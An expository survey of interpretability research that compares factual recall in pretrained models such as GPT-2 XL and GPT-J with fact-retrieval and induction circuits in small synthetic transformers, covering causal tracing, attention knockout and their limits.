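# Synthetic fact-retrieval circuits compared with factual recall in pretrained language models

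## Facts as triples, and how a recall mechanism is found

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to complete a statement about the world from what it learned in training. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a model that has learned the fact assigns a high probability to "Apple" as the next word. The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model's parameters must store it in some form, and a series of internal steps must retrieve it. Some researchers look for those steps by examining and disturbing large transformers (the type of neural network behind most current language models) already trained on huge amounts of natural text. Others train very small transformers from scratch on invented facts, hoping to explain the whole computation. The small models are much easier to understand, but only tests on large models can show whether they work the same way.

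Both groups write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute. The Beats Music prompt, from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), has the triple (Beats Music, owned by, Apple). The subject and relation together determine the attribute, which other papers call the object or the answer. Geva and colleagues treat every word outside the subject's name as part of the relation. They keep only prompts that the model completes correctly and take the single token it predicts as the attribute, even when that token is a fragment such as "Wash" for "Washington".

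A synthetic fact is a triple of meaningless symbols, such as s17, r3, a902. The model has to learn that the answer to s17 followed by r3 is a902. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on such sequences with 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, for a maximum of 65,536 facts. They paired subjects with answers at random, so general knowledge doesn't help and the model has to memorise every pair. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, scattered the subject and relation among meaningless filler tokens, so their model also has to find the two tokens that matter.

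### What a decoder transformer does with a prompt

A decoder transformer predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words: "Pietro Mennea", the name of an Italian sprinter, can come out as Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP, and each part adds something to the vector at every position. If i is the position and ℓ the layer, and one leaves out normalisation, the update is

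x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ − 1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the end the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

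Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head working at "by" computes a weight for each position it can draw on, multiplies the vectors there by a fixed learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the vector at "by". Elhage and colleagues point out that two separable operations are involved, since some of the head's parameters determine which positions it reads from and others determine what it copies from there. The head can also change what it copies. If the learned matrix turns a vector for "Beats Music" into a vector for "Apple", the head has stored the fact as well as moved information. The MLP works on each position separately. The architecture doesn't require facts to be stored in the MLPs, though that has been the common belief.

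Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "Music" in "Beats Music is owned by" is the same at every layer as it would be in "Beats Music is based in" or "Beats Music was founded by". The model therefore processes the subject in these prompts without access to the relation. It can build up many attributes of the subject in advance and select one later, or it can carry forward little more than the subject's identity and look up the fact at the prediction position, where the relation is also available. It can also do some of each. Much of the disagreement between published accounts of recall is about which of these mechanisms models use.

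The same rule makes the last token of the subject's name special, because it is the first position with access to the whole name. "Beats" on its own could begin many sentences. The argument also depends on word order. In "The official language of Mauritius is", the relation comes before the subject, so the model can already use the relation when it processes "Mauritius". Order matters less in the toy task of Nichani and colleagues, where the subject and relation can come in either order. Their model has one layer, so the final position draws directly on the original embeddings, before either token could have affected the other.

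### Looking up and remembering

Synthetic retrieval tasks test either copying from the prompt or recall from the weights, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a prompt reads s17 r3 a902, then some other triples, then s17 r3 again. A model can answer correctly by finding the earlier s17 r3 and copying what follows it. The fact need not have appeared in training, and the experimenter can give s17 a new answer in every prompt. If the prompt is only s17 r3, there is nothing to copy and the answer has to come from the weights. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) model these two ways of answering as separate in-context and in-weight predictors, with a gate that selects between them.

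A transformer trained on mixed data can learn both to use an example in the prompt and to recall what it stored in training, so a test has to distinguish the two. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) does this with two sets of test prompts, for a model of about 50,000 parameters trained on pairs of tokens. One set uses only rare tokens, so the model can succeed only by attending to the example in the prompt. The other set uses common tokens and leaves out the relevant pair, so the model has to rely on what it stored.

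*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a hybrid task, in which the relation comes from the prompt and the fact from the weights. The prompt gives two subjects with their answers, then a third subject alone. The model has to infer the relation from the two pairs and then produce the third answer from an MLP that already holds the facts.

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", a model has to recall the owner from its weights. A toy model that copies from its prompt can still help show how attention heads find and move information, but it has no stored facts, so studying it can't show where a pretrained model stores them.

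### What "clean" and "one-to-one" mean

Synthetic datasets restrict facts in several ways, but papers don't name these restrictions consistently. Nichani and colleagues call their relations one-to-one, meaning that each pair of subject and relation has exactly one answer. This rules out a relation like "city", which for France could give Paris or Toulouse, but it still allows two subjects to share an answer. Ravfogel and colleagues also require that no two subjects share an answer, which makes each relation a bijection.

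People who build knowledge bases use "one-to-one" in roughly this stricter sense. *BEAR* (2024), a benchmark of relational knowledge, gives has-capital as an example of one-to-one, has-language as many-to-one and shares-border-with as many-to-many. By that standard, most real facts are not one-to-one. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested several language models on 34,039 facts from T-REx, which links Wikidata facts to Wikipedia text. Only 937 of those facts, under 3 percent, belonged to one-to-one relations, and these came from 2 of the 41 relations.

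Another condition is whether different relations share the same possible answers. Nichani and colleagues give each relation its own set of answers, such as presidents for one and capitals for another, while Ravfogel and colleagues draw the answers to all relations from one pool.

| Facts | One answer per subject and relation | No two subjects share an answer | Separate answers for each relation |
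|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, synthetic | yes | not required | yes |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, synthetic | yes | yes | no |
| T-REx, one-to-one | yes | yes | not required |
| T-REx, many-to-one | yes | no | not required |
| T-REx, many-to-many | no | no | not required |

The last column affects what the model has to compute. If every relation has its own answers, the attributes of s17 and the possible answers to r3 have exactly one member in common, a902. A model could give one point to every attribute of s17 and one point to every possible answer to r3, then choose the item with the highest total, without combining subject and relation in any way beyond this addition. This fails when the relations are bijections onto a shared pool, because every item in the pool is a possible answer to r3, so the relation alone rules nothing out. Real relations fall between these two cases.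 For example, the T-REx set has separate relations for a person's native language, the language a person used, a film's original language and a country's official language, all of which have the name of a language as their answer.

The remaining simplifications are less confusing. Each synthetic item is usually one token, while real names often take several. Synthetic facts usually appear about equally often in training, while real facts range from very common to very obscure. A given relation is always written as the same symbol, while English can use "is owned by", "belongs to" or "a subsidiary of". Random pairing also removes the regularities that make it possible to guess some real facts from others, such as a person's native language from their birthplace.

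Tests on real facts are also partly controlled. Petroni and colleagues accepted only single-token answers and wrote one sentence template per relation by hand. They argued that their scores are a lower bound on the models' factual knowledge, since another wording might have produced better results. For relations with several right answers, they removed the other known answers from the ranking before scoring. Even so, BERT-large, the strongest model they compared, ranked the right word first for 74.5 percent of one-to-one facts and only 24.3 percent of many-to-many facts. The one-to-one figure covers only two relations, so the gap may partly reflect how well known the facts are. They found that accuracy rose with the number of times the answer appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did.

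### Kinds of evidence

Two common methods only read the model's internal states. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a company's owner, from the vectors inside the model. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information but not that the model uses it, because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the words that score highest. This needs no training, but Geva and colleagues caution that it only approximates what the vector encodes, especially in early layers.

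Ablation removes the contribution of a head or an MLP by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. The researcher then checks whether the model still answers correctly. A wrong answer can have many causes, however. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The model has to detect that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and an ablation that disrupts any of these steps will spoil the answer.

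Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one internal state, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that state carries information about the landmark. Swapping states between prompts with "the city of" and "the country of" tests for information about the relation in the same way. Putting a correct state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and putting a corrupted state into a correct run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the answer requires both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, even though A is necessary. Corrupting A alone also has no effect if B is enough to produce the answer, even if the model was using A,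 and some models do have backup heads that partly compensate for a damaged one. The two interventions of this family that matter most for factual recall are causal tracing, which restores single states after corrupting the subject, and attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions.

Patching cannot show whether a component retrieved a fact or passed it on, because an internal state at a late layer contains everything that earlier layers put there, and patching replaces all of it at once. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, therefore swap weights instead of states. They fine-tuned pretrained models on new facts, mostly about invented films, and then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights inserted only at chosen token positions or in chosen components. Inserting them at the first name in the sentence and at the last token nearly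 restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while inserting them at all the other positions left it near zero. This is strong evidence about where those facts enter the computation, but facts learned in pretraining may follow a different route.

Probing and the logit lens give correlational evidence, while ablation, patching and weight swapping give causal evidence because the researcher changes something and observes the effect. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also classifies probing as association, and ablation and patching as intervention. Causal evidence still has limits, since a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompts used and the particular difference between them.

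Ravfogel and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. They intervened on their toy models to confirm how these models select an answer, but they only trained probes on five pretrained models, which they list as a limitation. Showing that the pretrained models use the same mechanism would require intervening on them too.

### Four questions for any recall mechanism

Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps: the model enriches the subject's vector with attributes, the relation reaches the last position, and attention heads extract the requested attribute. Not every model need work this way. Turned into questions, with storage as a question of its own, the steps make a frame that fits large and small models alike:

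1. Where does the model assemble the subject's information?
2. What stores the fact: an MLP, the attention heads, the embeddings, or several of these?
3. How does the relation reach the position where the model predicts the answer?
4. What picks out the requested attribute from everything else the model could say about the subject?

For the sequence s17, r3, a902, the first and third questions are almost trivial. The subject is a single token, so it needs no assembling, and the model makes its prediction at r3, so the relation doesn't have to be moved to another position. The third question matters again when the sequence includes filler tokens and a closing marker, as in the task of Nichani and colleagues, because the model then has to bring both the subject and the relation to the final position. The first question matters fully only when subjects are names of several tokens, such as Pietro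 Mennea.

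## Recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, located by causal tracing and attention knockout

The best-known account of how pretrained models handle such names and recall facts about them dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based on two models that are now old and small. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL (2019) has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. GPT-J (2021), from the research group EleutherAI, has 6 billion in 28 layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that matter most for a correct answer. Geva and colleagues then introduced attention knockout to find the layers at which information about the subject and the relation reaches the final position. The two methods measure different things, and both have weaknesses that affect how much we can trust the comparison with toy models.

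### The CounterFact prompts

Both groups took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for testing ways to edit facts in a model. One record contains the true triple (Gazi University, headquarters in, Ankara), a false attribute to replace the true one (Glasgow), and a prompt from a hand-written template, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". It also contains prompts for checking what else an edit changes. Studying recall requires only the true triple and its prompt.

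The records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 attributes, which means many subjects share an answer, whereas the toy datasets are bijections. Because answers are shared, a model can get some facts right by guessing a common answer or by inferring the answer from what a name looks like.

Meng and colleagues also kept only facts the model got right. They let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt and accepted the fact if the correct attribute came before any other capitalised word. They drew 1,000 of these prompts at random. Even on this sample, the model gave the correct token an average probability of only 27.0 percent. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 correctly answered prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

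### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model on each prompt in three ways. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens only. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model can no longer identify the subject and usually fails to predict the correct answer. The restored run starts with the same noise, but the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run at one position i and one layer ℓ. The model then computes everything after that point without further changes.

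Two differences in the probability of the answer summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect of x(i, ℓ) = P(corrupted run with x(i, ℓ) restored) − P(corrupted run)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much of that probability returns when a single clean vector is restored, so it tests whether that vector is sufficient to recover the answer.

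Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten noise samples per prompt. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 percent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The drop can be much larger for a single prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example where noise on the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 percent.

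Restoring single vectors had a strong effect at two sites. The late site, as Meng and colleagues call it, is the final token in the last layers. An effect is expected there because the model computes its prediction from that token's last vector, so restoring the vector necessarily restores the answer. The early site is the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovers 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. Meng and colleagues had not expected this, because the model still has to process the rest of the sentence and run several more layers before it predicts anything.

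Causal tracing can track only the information that the noise corrupts. The words for the relation stay uncorrupted in all three runs, so the method can't show how information about the relation reaches the prediction.

### What the MLPs and the attention heads contribute

Meng and colleagues also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the final token, attention mattered more, with its largest effect around layer 32.

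They then tested whether the clean vector's effect depends on the MLPs above it. They again restored a vector at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position at their values from the corrupted run. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers helped about as much as before. It seems that MLPs must process the early vector before it can help the prediction, and that this processing is complete by the higher layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no such pattern.

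From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts. In their account, each of these MLPs receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds stored properties of that subject. These additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in the upper layers copies the sum to the final token. They also conjectured that it matters little which middle layer stores a given fact.

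The experiment is consistent with this proposal but doesn't prove it. Freezing the MLPs would do the same damage if they only combined "Space", "Need" and "le" into one vector that identifies the Space Needle, and some later component looked up the city. Causal tracing shows that the model needs MLP processing at the last subject token, but not whether that processing assembles the name or retrieves the fact.

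Traces of GPT-J, two smaller GPT-2 models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX look much like those of GPT-2 XL, although the layers with the strongest effects differ. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers also has a clear effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggested that the attention parameters may store some of the facts, or that these models, which have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, may have to gather the tokens of a name within one or two layers. A follow-up by the same group, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), repeated the freezing test on GPT-J and favoured the second explanation.

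### How much the early site owes to the method

The early site looks sharp in the original plots partly because of choices in the procedure. Large random noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, which may make its components behave abnormally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) instead swapped one real subject for another, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. For the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did, and with swapping the peak around layer 16 hardly stood out from the other layers. The paper doesn't conclude that the results with noise are false, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

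Restoring several layers together also enlarges the peak. Using noise as the corruption, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The joint peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring a window may just keep out corrupted information more effectively than restoring one layer.

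How much the last subject token stands out depends on the metric and on how the subject is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects and measured probability, the MLP effects at that token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle tokens of the name. The ratio fell to 1.22 when they measured the logit difference, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the answer for the other subject. When they used noise instead of swapping subjects, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so in the last case the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the final one.

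There is still good evidence that subject information passes through middle MLPs. The same evidence gives weaker support for a single decisive location, and "layer 15" or "layer 17" is best read as the centre of a broad range of layers that each contribute a little.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues looked for critical transfers between positions by cutting attention links. A head first computes a raw score for every pair of positions, and then converts the scores for each reading position into weights that add up to one. Before the conversion the model adds a mask M to the scores. To stop position r from drawing on position c in a given layer, Geva and colleagues set

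M(r, c) = −∞ for every head in that layer

which makes the weight exactly zero. Transformers of this kind already use the same mask to keep each position from drawing on later ones.

In the main experiment, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position, where the model predicts the answer, to the subject's tokens, to all the non-subject tokens, or to itself. They applied the block to a window of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, moved the window up through the model, and recorded how much of its original probability the answer lost at each step.

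Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced that probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other positions, which represent the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject. The order was the same in prompts that put the relation before the subject.

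A further test on GPT-2 XL left the final position with access to only one of the subject's tokens. The prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the subject's last, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent if it was the first or second-to-last. This confirms that the last subject token is important, without adding noise to the input.

Some of the 60 percent loss is unrelated to factual recall. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position in a prompt causes a large loss whatever token is there, and in many prompts that token belongs to the subject. When they left the first position open, the loss from blocking the subject fell to at most 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the loss from blocking the non-subject positions fell from about 20 percent to under 5 percent. The two separate peaks remained in both models. Blocking the relation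 in only one layer of GPT-2 XL, rather than a window of layers, made no significant difference, which suggests that the transfer is spread over several layers.

Attention knockout can miss a transfer because the information may have crossed before the first blocked layer or taken an indirect route. In "The official language of Mauritius is", the relation can enter the vector at "Mauritius" and travel from there to the final position, so blocking the direct link from the relation words to the final position won't stop it. Geva and colleagues blocked links across windows of layers to reduce this leakage. They argue that a link that proves critical despite leakage really is critical, which seems right, but a link that appears unimportant may still have been in use.

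### What accumulates at the last subject token

The causal tracing and attention knockout experiments do not show what the vector at the last subject token contains when the final position attends to it. It could encode only the subject's identity. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this vector and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens for "Iron Man" include Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. At layer 22 of GPT-J, those for the quarterback Joe Montana include NFL, football and retired.

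To measure this over many subjects, they defined the attributes rate as the share of the 50 tokens that also occur in a set of words associated with the subject. They built each set by retrieving 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for the subject and keeping those with its exact name in the text or title. Removing common words and very short tokens left an average of about 1,150 tokens per subject for the GPT-2 XL sample and 1,070 for GPT-J. At the last subject token, the rate rises through the layers to nearly 50 percent. In the middle and upper layers, it stays well below that at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final position.

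The measure is generous because it counts a word as an attribute if the word occurs in a paragraph that mentions the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens include Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. A high rate shows that many related words can be read from the vector, but not that the vector encodes where Sukarno was born or what office he held. The evidence is also only correlational, because the measure reads the vector without changing it.

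Some of these associations are present before the first layer, and the layers must add the rest. The static embedding of the best single token in a name has an attributes rate of 19.3 percent in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 percent in GPT-J. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens in a name gives rates of only 4.1 and 11.5 percent.

Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout to test which part of a layer adds the subject's attributes. They zeroed the output of either the MLPs or the attention heads at the last subject token across ten consecutive layers, then measured the attributes rate in later layers. Removing the early MLPs of GPT-2 XL lowered the rate at layer 40 by about 88 percent on average, while removing attention lowered it by less than 30 percent. They call the build-up of attributes at the last subject token subject enrichment.

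They also inspected individual parts of the MLP outputs by hand. At layer 4, one part that contributes strongly for the composer Leonard Bernstein favours "violin", "opera" and "orchestra". At layer 20, one for Beats Music favours "Technologies", "Apple" and "iPod". They did not count how often such cases occur. The early examples mostly relate to the subject's general field, which is easier to supply than a specific fact.

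Sublayer knockout is a causal test of what produces the enriched vector. But it measures the attributes rate, not the model's answer, so it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the related words. It also points to earlier MLPs than causal tracing does. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLPs in both early and middle layers store factual associations.

### How heads extract the attribute

The final position already has information about the relation when it draws on the subject. Geva and colleagues suggested that attention then carries the attribute itself from the subject to the final position. To test this, they applied the output matrix to the attention update at the final position in each layer. They counted an extraction event if the highest-scoring token was the model's final prediction.

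Attention produced at least one such event in 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 76.7 percent of the GPT-J prompts, which is the basis for the claim that heads extract the attribute in about 70 percent of predictions. These events occur mostly in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject harms predictions most. Attention is the main route for extraction in these models, but MLPs at the final position also produced events in 31.3 percent of the prompts for GPT-2 XL and 41 percent for GPT-J.

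The attribute was seldom the top-ranked word at the last subject token, so attention heads were not usually just copying the top word at that position. In GPT-2 XL, the attribute's average rank there was about 1,000, and the attention update raised it to first. Rank 1,000 is in the top 2 percent of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so enrichment moves the attribute near the top, but the heads still have to select it from many candidates.

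Extraction depends on both the subject and the non-subject positions. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2 percent of prompts had an extraction event. Blocking the final position's access to the subject lowered that share to 30.2 percent, and blocking its access to the non-subject positions lowered it to 31.5 percent. When the final position could access only the last subject token and itself, the share was 44.4 percent.

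Geva and colleagues also gave the attention heads vectors from earlier layers. Doing this for the subject lowered the extraction rate by up to half, which is the best evidence that the heads use enrichment. Doing it for the other words did less harm. The rate was only 5 percent with raw embeddings for those words, but already 59 percent with vectors from after the first layer. The words for the relation seem to need very little processing before the final position can use them.

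The learned matrix that a head applies to what it reads may itself hold facts. If W is that matrix and E the matrix of token embeddings, one can compute

G = EᵀWE

which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" gives the amount by which the head raises the score of "Apple" when it draws on the embedding of "iPod". Geva and colleagues checked whether the correct attribute was among the top ten entries for any token in the subject's name. For 30.2 percent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found a head for which it was. In those cases the link between subject and attribute is in the attention parameters. The GPT-2 XL mappings are spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and some heads hold hundreds of them.

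The matrix G describes what a head would do with plain embeddings. In the running model, the head receives vectors that many layers have already changed, so G is only an approximation. The entries in G also don't depend on the relation in the prompt. A head that turns "iPod" into "Apple" promotes "Apple" whether the prompt is about the iPod's maker or its release year, unless the relation affects how strongly the head attends to "iPod" or other components outweigh the head. Later work on the Pythia models measures separately what a head adds from the subject's tokens and from the relation's tokens.

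Some of the mappings look more like rules of thumb about names than facts about individuals. One head maps "van" in "Philippus van Limborch" to "Amsterdam", and another maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "von" to "German" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". Such a head will often help the model answer correctly about someone who wasn't in its training data.

### Correct answers that are not recall

Both original studies treat a correct answer as a recalled fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts for GPT-2 XL and judged that 510 probably allow a shortcut, such as inferring a person's nationality from the sound of the name. They also classed 365 as facts the model is unlikely to have memorised, because few people visit the subject's Wikipedia page.

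They then assembled a set of prompts for each of four situations. The exact recall set uses popular facts that the model gets right across several wordings and that offer no obvious shortcut. The set for shortcuts, which they call heuristics, uses invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. In the guesswork set, the model's answers change with the wording of the prompt. The last set uses ordinary Wikipedia sentences whose next word isn't a fact.

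In a repeat of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token. For shortcuts, no position was decisive, and for guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the final token mattered most. Yet a mixture with only one third exact recall again peaked at the last subject token. An average over correct answers can therefore show a mechanism that most of the prompts don't use. The exact-recall prompts may dominate the average because the model tends to be more confident on them.

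Attention knockout results also differed for each kind of prompt. The figures are losses in the predicted token's probability in GPT-2 XL, and the first row is for the original CounterFact sample.

| Prompts | Loss from blocking the subject | Loss from blocking the other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct CounterFact answers | up to 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
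| Ordinary text | 7% | 50% |

For invented people, blocking information from the subject did not change the prediction. Information flow in true recall is thus stronger from the subject and weaker from the relation than Geva and colleagues reported. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some doubtful cases through. Their exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but only 191 distinct facts. They found the same overall pattern of tracing results in Llama 2 7B and 13B.

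None of these experiments shows where recall fails when a model has learned a fact but doesn't produce it, and sorting the correct answers doesn't help with this. The prompts are also single short sentences from templates, and Saynova and colleagues used only templates that begin with the subject. In longer text, the subject's name may come many sentences before the question, with several other subjects in between.

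### The four questions for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

The model usually assembles its representation of the subject at the last subject token, over the early and middle layers. Tracing and knockout provide causal evidence for this. Meng and colleagues show exceptions in single traces. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it is "Mitsubishi". "Electric" adds little that helps find the city. Evidently, the model can assemble the subject before the end of a name if an earlier part is enough.

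Early and middle MLPs supply most of the subject enrichment, some upper attention heads hold direct links from subject to attribute, and the embeddings already contain a few associations. Causal experiments show that the MLPs are needed, while the evidence for links inside the heads comes from reading their weights. Meng and colleagues sought further evidence that MLPs store facts by editing one MLP matrix so that GPT-2 XL placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* showed that edits also work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. The division between MLPs and attention may also differ across models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the last subject token in Qwen-based models.

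Attention carries information about the relation from the relation's words to the final position, in earlier layers than it carries information about the subject. Geva and colleagues call this relation propagation. The evidence is causal, but the effect is smaller when attention to the first position is left unblocked or the prompts are restricted to exact recall.

In about 70 percent of predictions, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute from the enriched subject vector and bring it to the final position. Geva and colleagues describe the vector at the final position as a query for one attribute of the subject. Their experiments show that extraction needs both vectors. They didn't test whether changing the relation in the query makes the heads extract a different attribute of the same subject, so how the relation affects which attribute is extracted is the least certain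 part of the account.

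## Looking up a value given in the prompt

How attention heads find and move information is easiest to study when the prompt already contains the answer. In associative recall, the prompt lists key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model has to give that key's value. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example H 1 C 4 M 7 C, where the answer is 4.

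### Two heads in two layers

A model with one attention layer has trouble with this task. The C at the end can find the earlier C, because the two tokens have the same embedding, but copying from there only gives C again. The vector at "4" holds the right answer, but before the first layer it contains no trace of the C that precedes it. A model with two layers can solve the problem with a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second:

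1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds a transformed copy of the token there. The vector at "4" now contains "4" and "follows C", and the vector at "7" contains "7" and "follows M".
2. At the final C, the induction head compares C with these marks. Only "4" has the mark "follows C", so nearly all the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position and raises the score of 4 in the prediction.

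Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the matching step as an associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. If e(k) is the embedding of token k and f(k) is the transformed copy that means "follows k", the matrix is

W = Σₖ e(k) f(k)ᵀ

and the raw attention score of a position with vector x is e(C)ᵀWx. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so e(C)ᵀe(C) is close to 1 and e(C)ᵀe(M) is close to 0. The score is therefore about 1 at "4", where x contains f(C), and about 0 elsewhere. Multiplying W by a large number concentrates the attention on the match. W has a term for every token that can serve as a key but none for the pair of C and 4, which exists only in the vectors that the model computes for this prompt.

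The marking step also appeared in deeper toy models. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three 12-layer transformers on chained lookups, in which each value is the key to the next. In all three, the earliest useful head joined the two tokens of each pair, but the rest of the circuit differed between models. Muşat also tested large language models on such puzzles, but measured only their accuracy.

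### Pairs fixed in the prompt and pairs fixed in the data

Bietti and colleagues designed a task that mixes lookup with memorisation, using a vocabulary of 65 characters. After most characters, the next one follows fixed probabilities taken from Shakespeare's text. A few trigger characters are each followed by the same character throughout a sequence, but that character changes in the next sequence. A model can memorise the Shakespeare probabilities, but it has to find each trigger's successor in the prompt.

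A standard two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99 percent accuracy when every sequence used the same trigger characters, and with 95 percent accuracy when the triggers varied between sequences. A one-layer model reached about 55 percent. When the triggers stayed the same, the induction head responded only to those characters, so its weights had stored which characters to look up.

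To find out which weights learn which pairs, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They trained only the matching matrix of each head, the output matrix of the induction head, and a linear layer that replaced the MLP. The linear layer learned the Shakespeare pairs quickly, while the attention matrices took longer to learn the lookup. This division results partly from the design, because freezing the other matrices left fewer places to store the pairs. However, they report similar observations with more complete architectures.

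In a further experiment, Bietti and colleagues removed the linear layer and froze chosen matrices for the first 300 training steps. The matching matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The output matrix could learn by itself because, once a trigger has appeared with its successor, the correct next character must be somewhere in the sequence. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly can therefore learn to raise the scores of the characters it attends to. The induction head's matching matrix then learned more easily than the previous-token head's, though training both together worked best. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps in this order are enough to produce the circuit.

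The previous-token head is slow to learn partly because it has to store "position 9 attends to position 8" and "position 10 attends to position 9" as separate pairs. It learned the early positions much faster than the late ones. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a version of the circuit that uses relative positions, so the head has to store only the offset "one back".

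The model adds the outputs of the induction head and the linear layer, so the two can conflict. If the triggers never change, the linear layer can leave them out of its memorised pairs. If they vary, the same character requires a lookup in one sequence and a memorised pair in another. In that case, the trained model usually followed the induction head, but it tended to follow the memorised pairs when they already made the character retrieved by the head likely.

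### How this differs from recalling a fact

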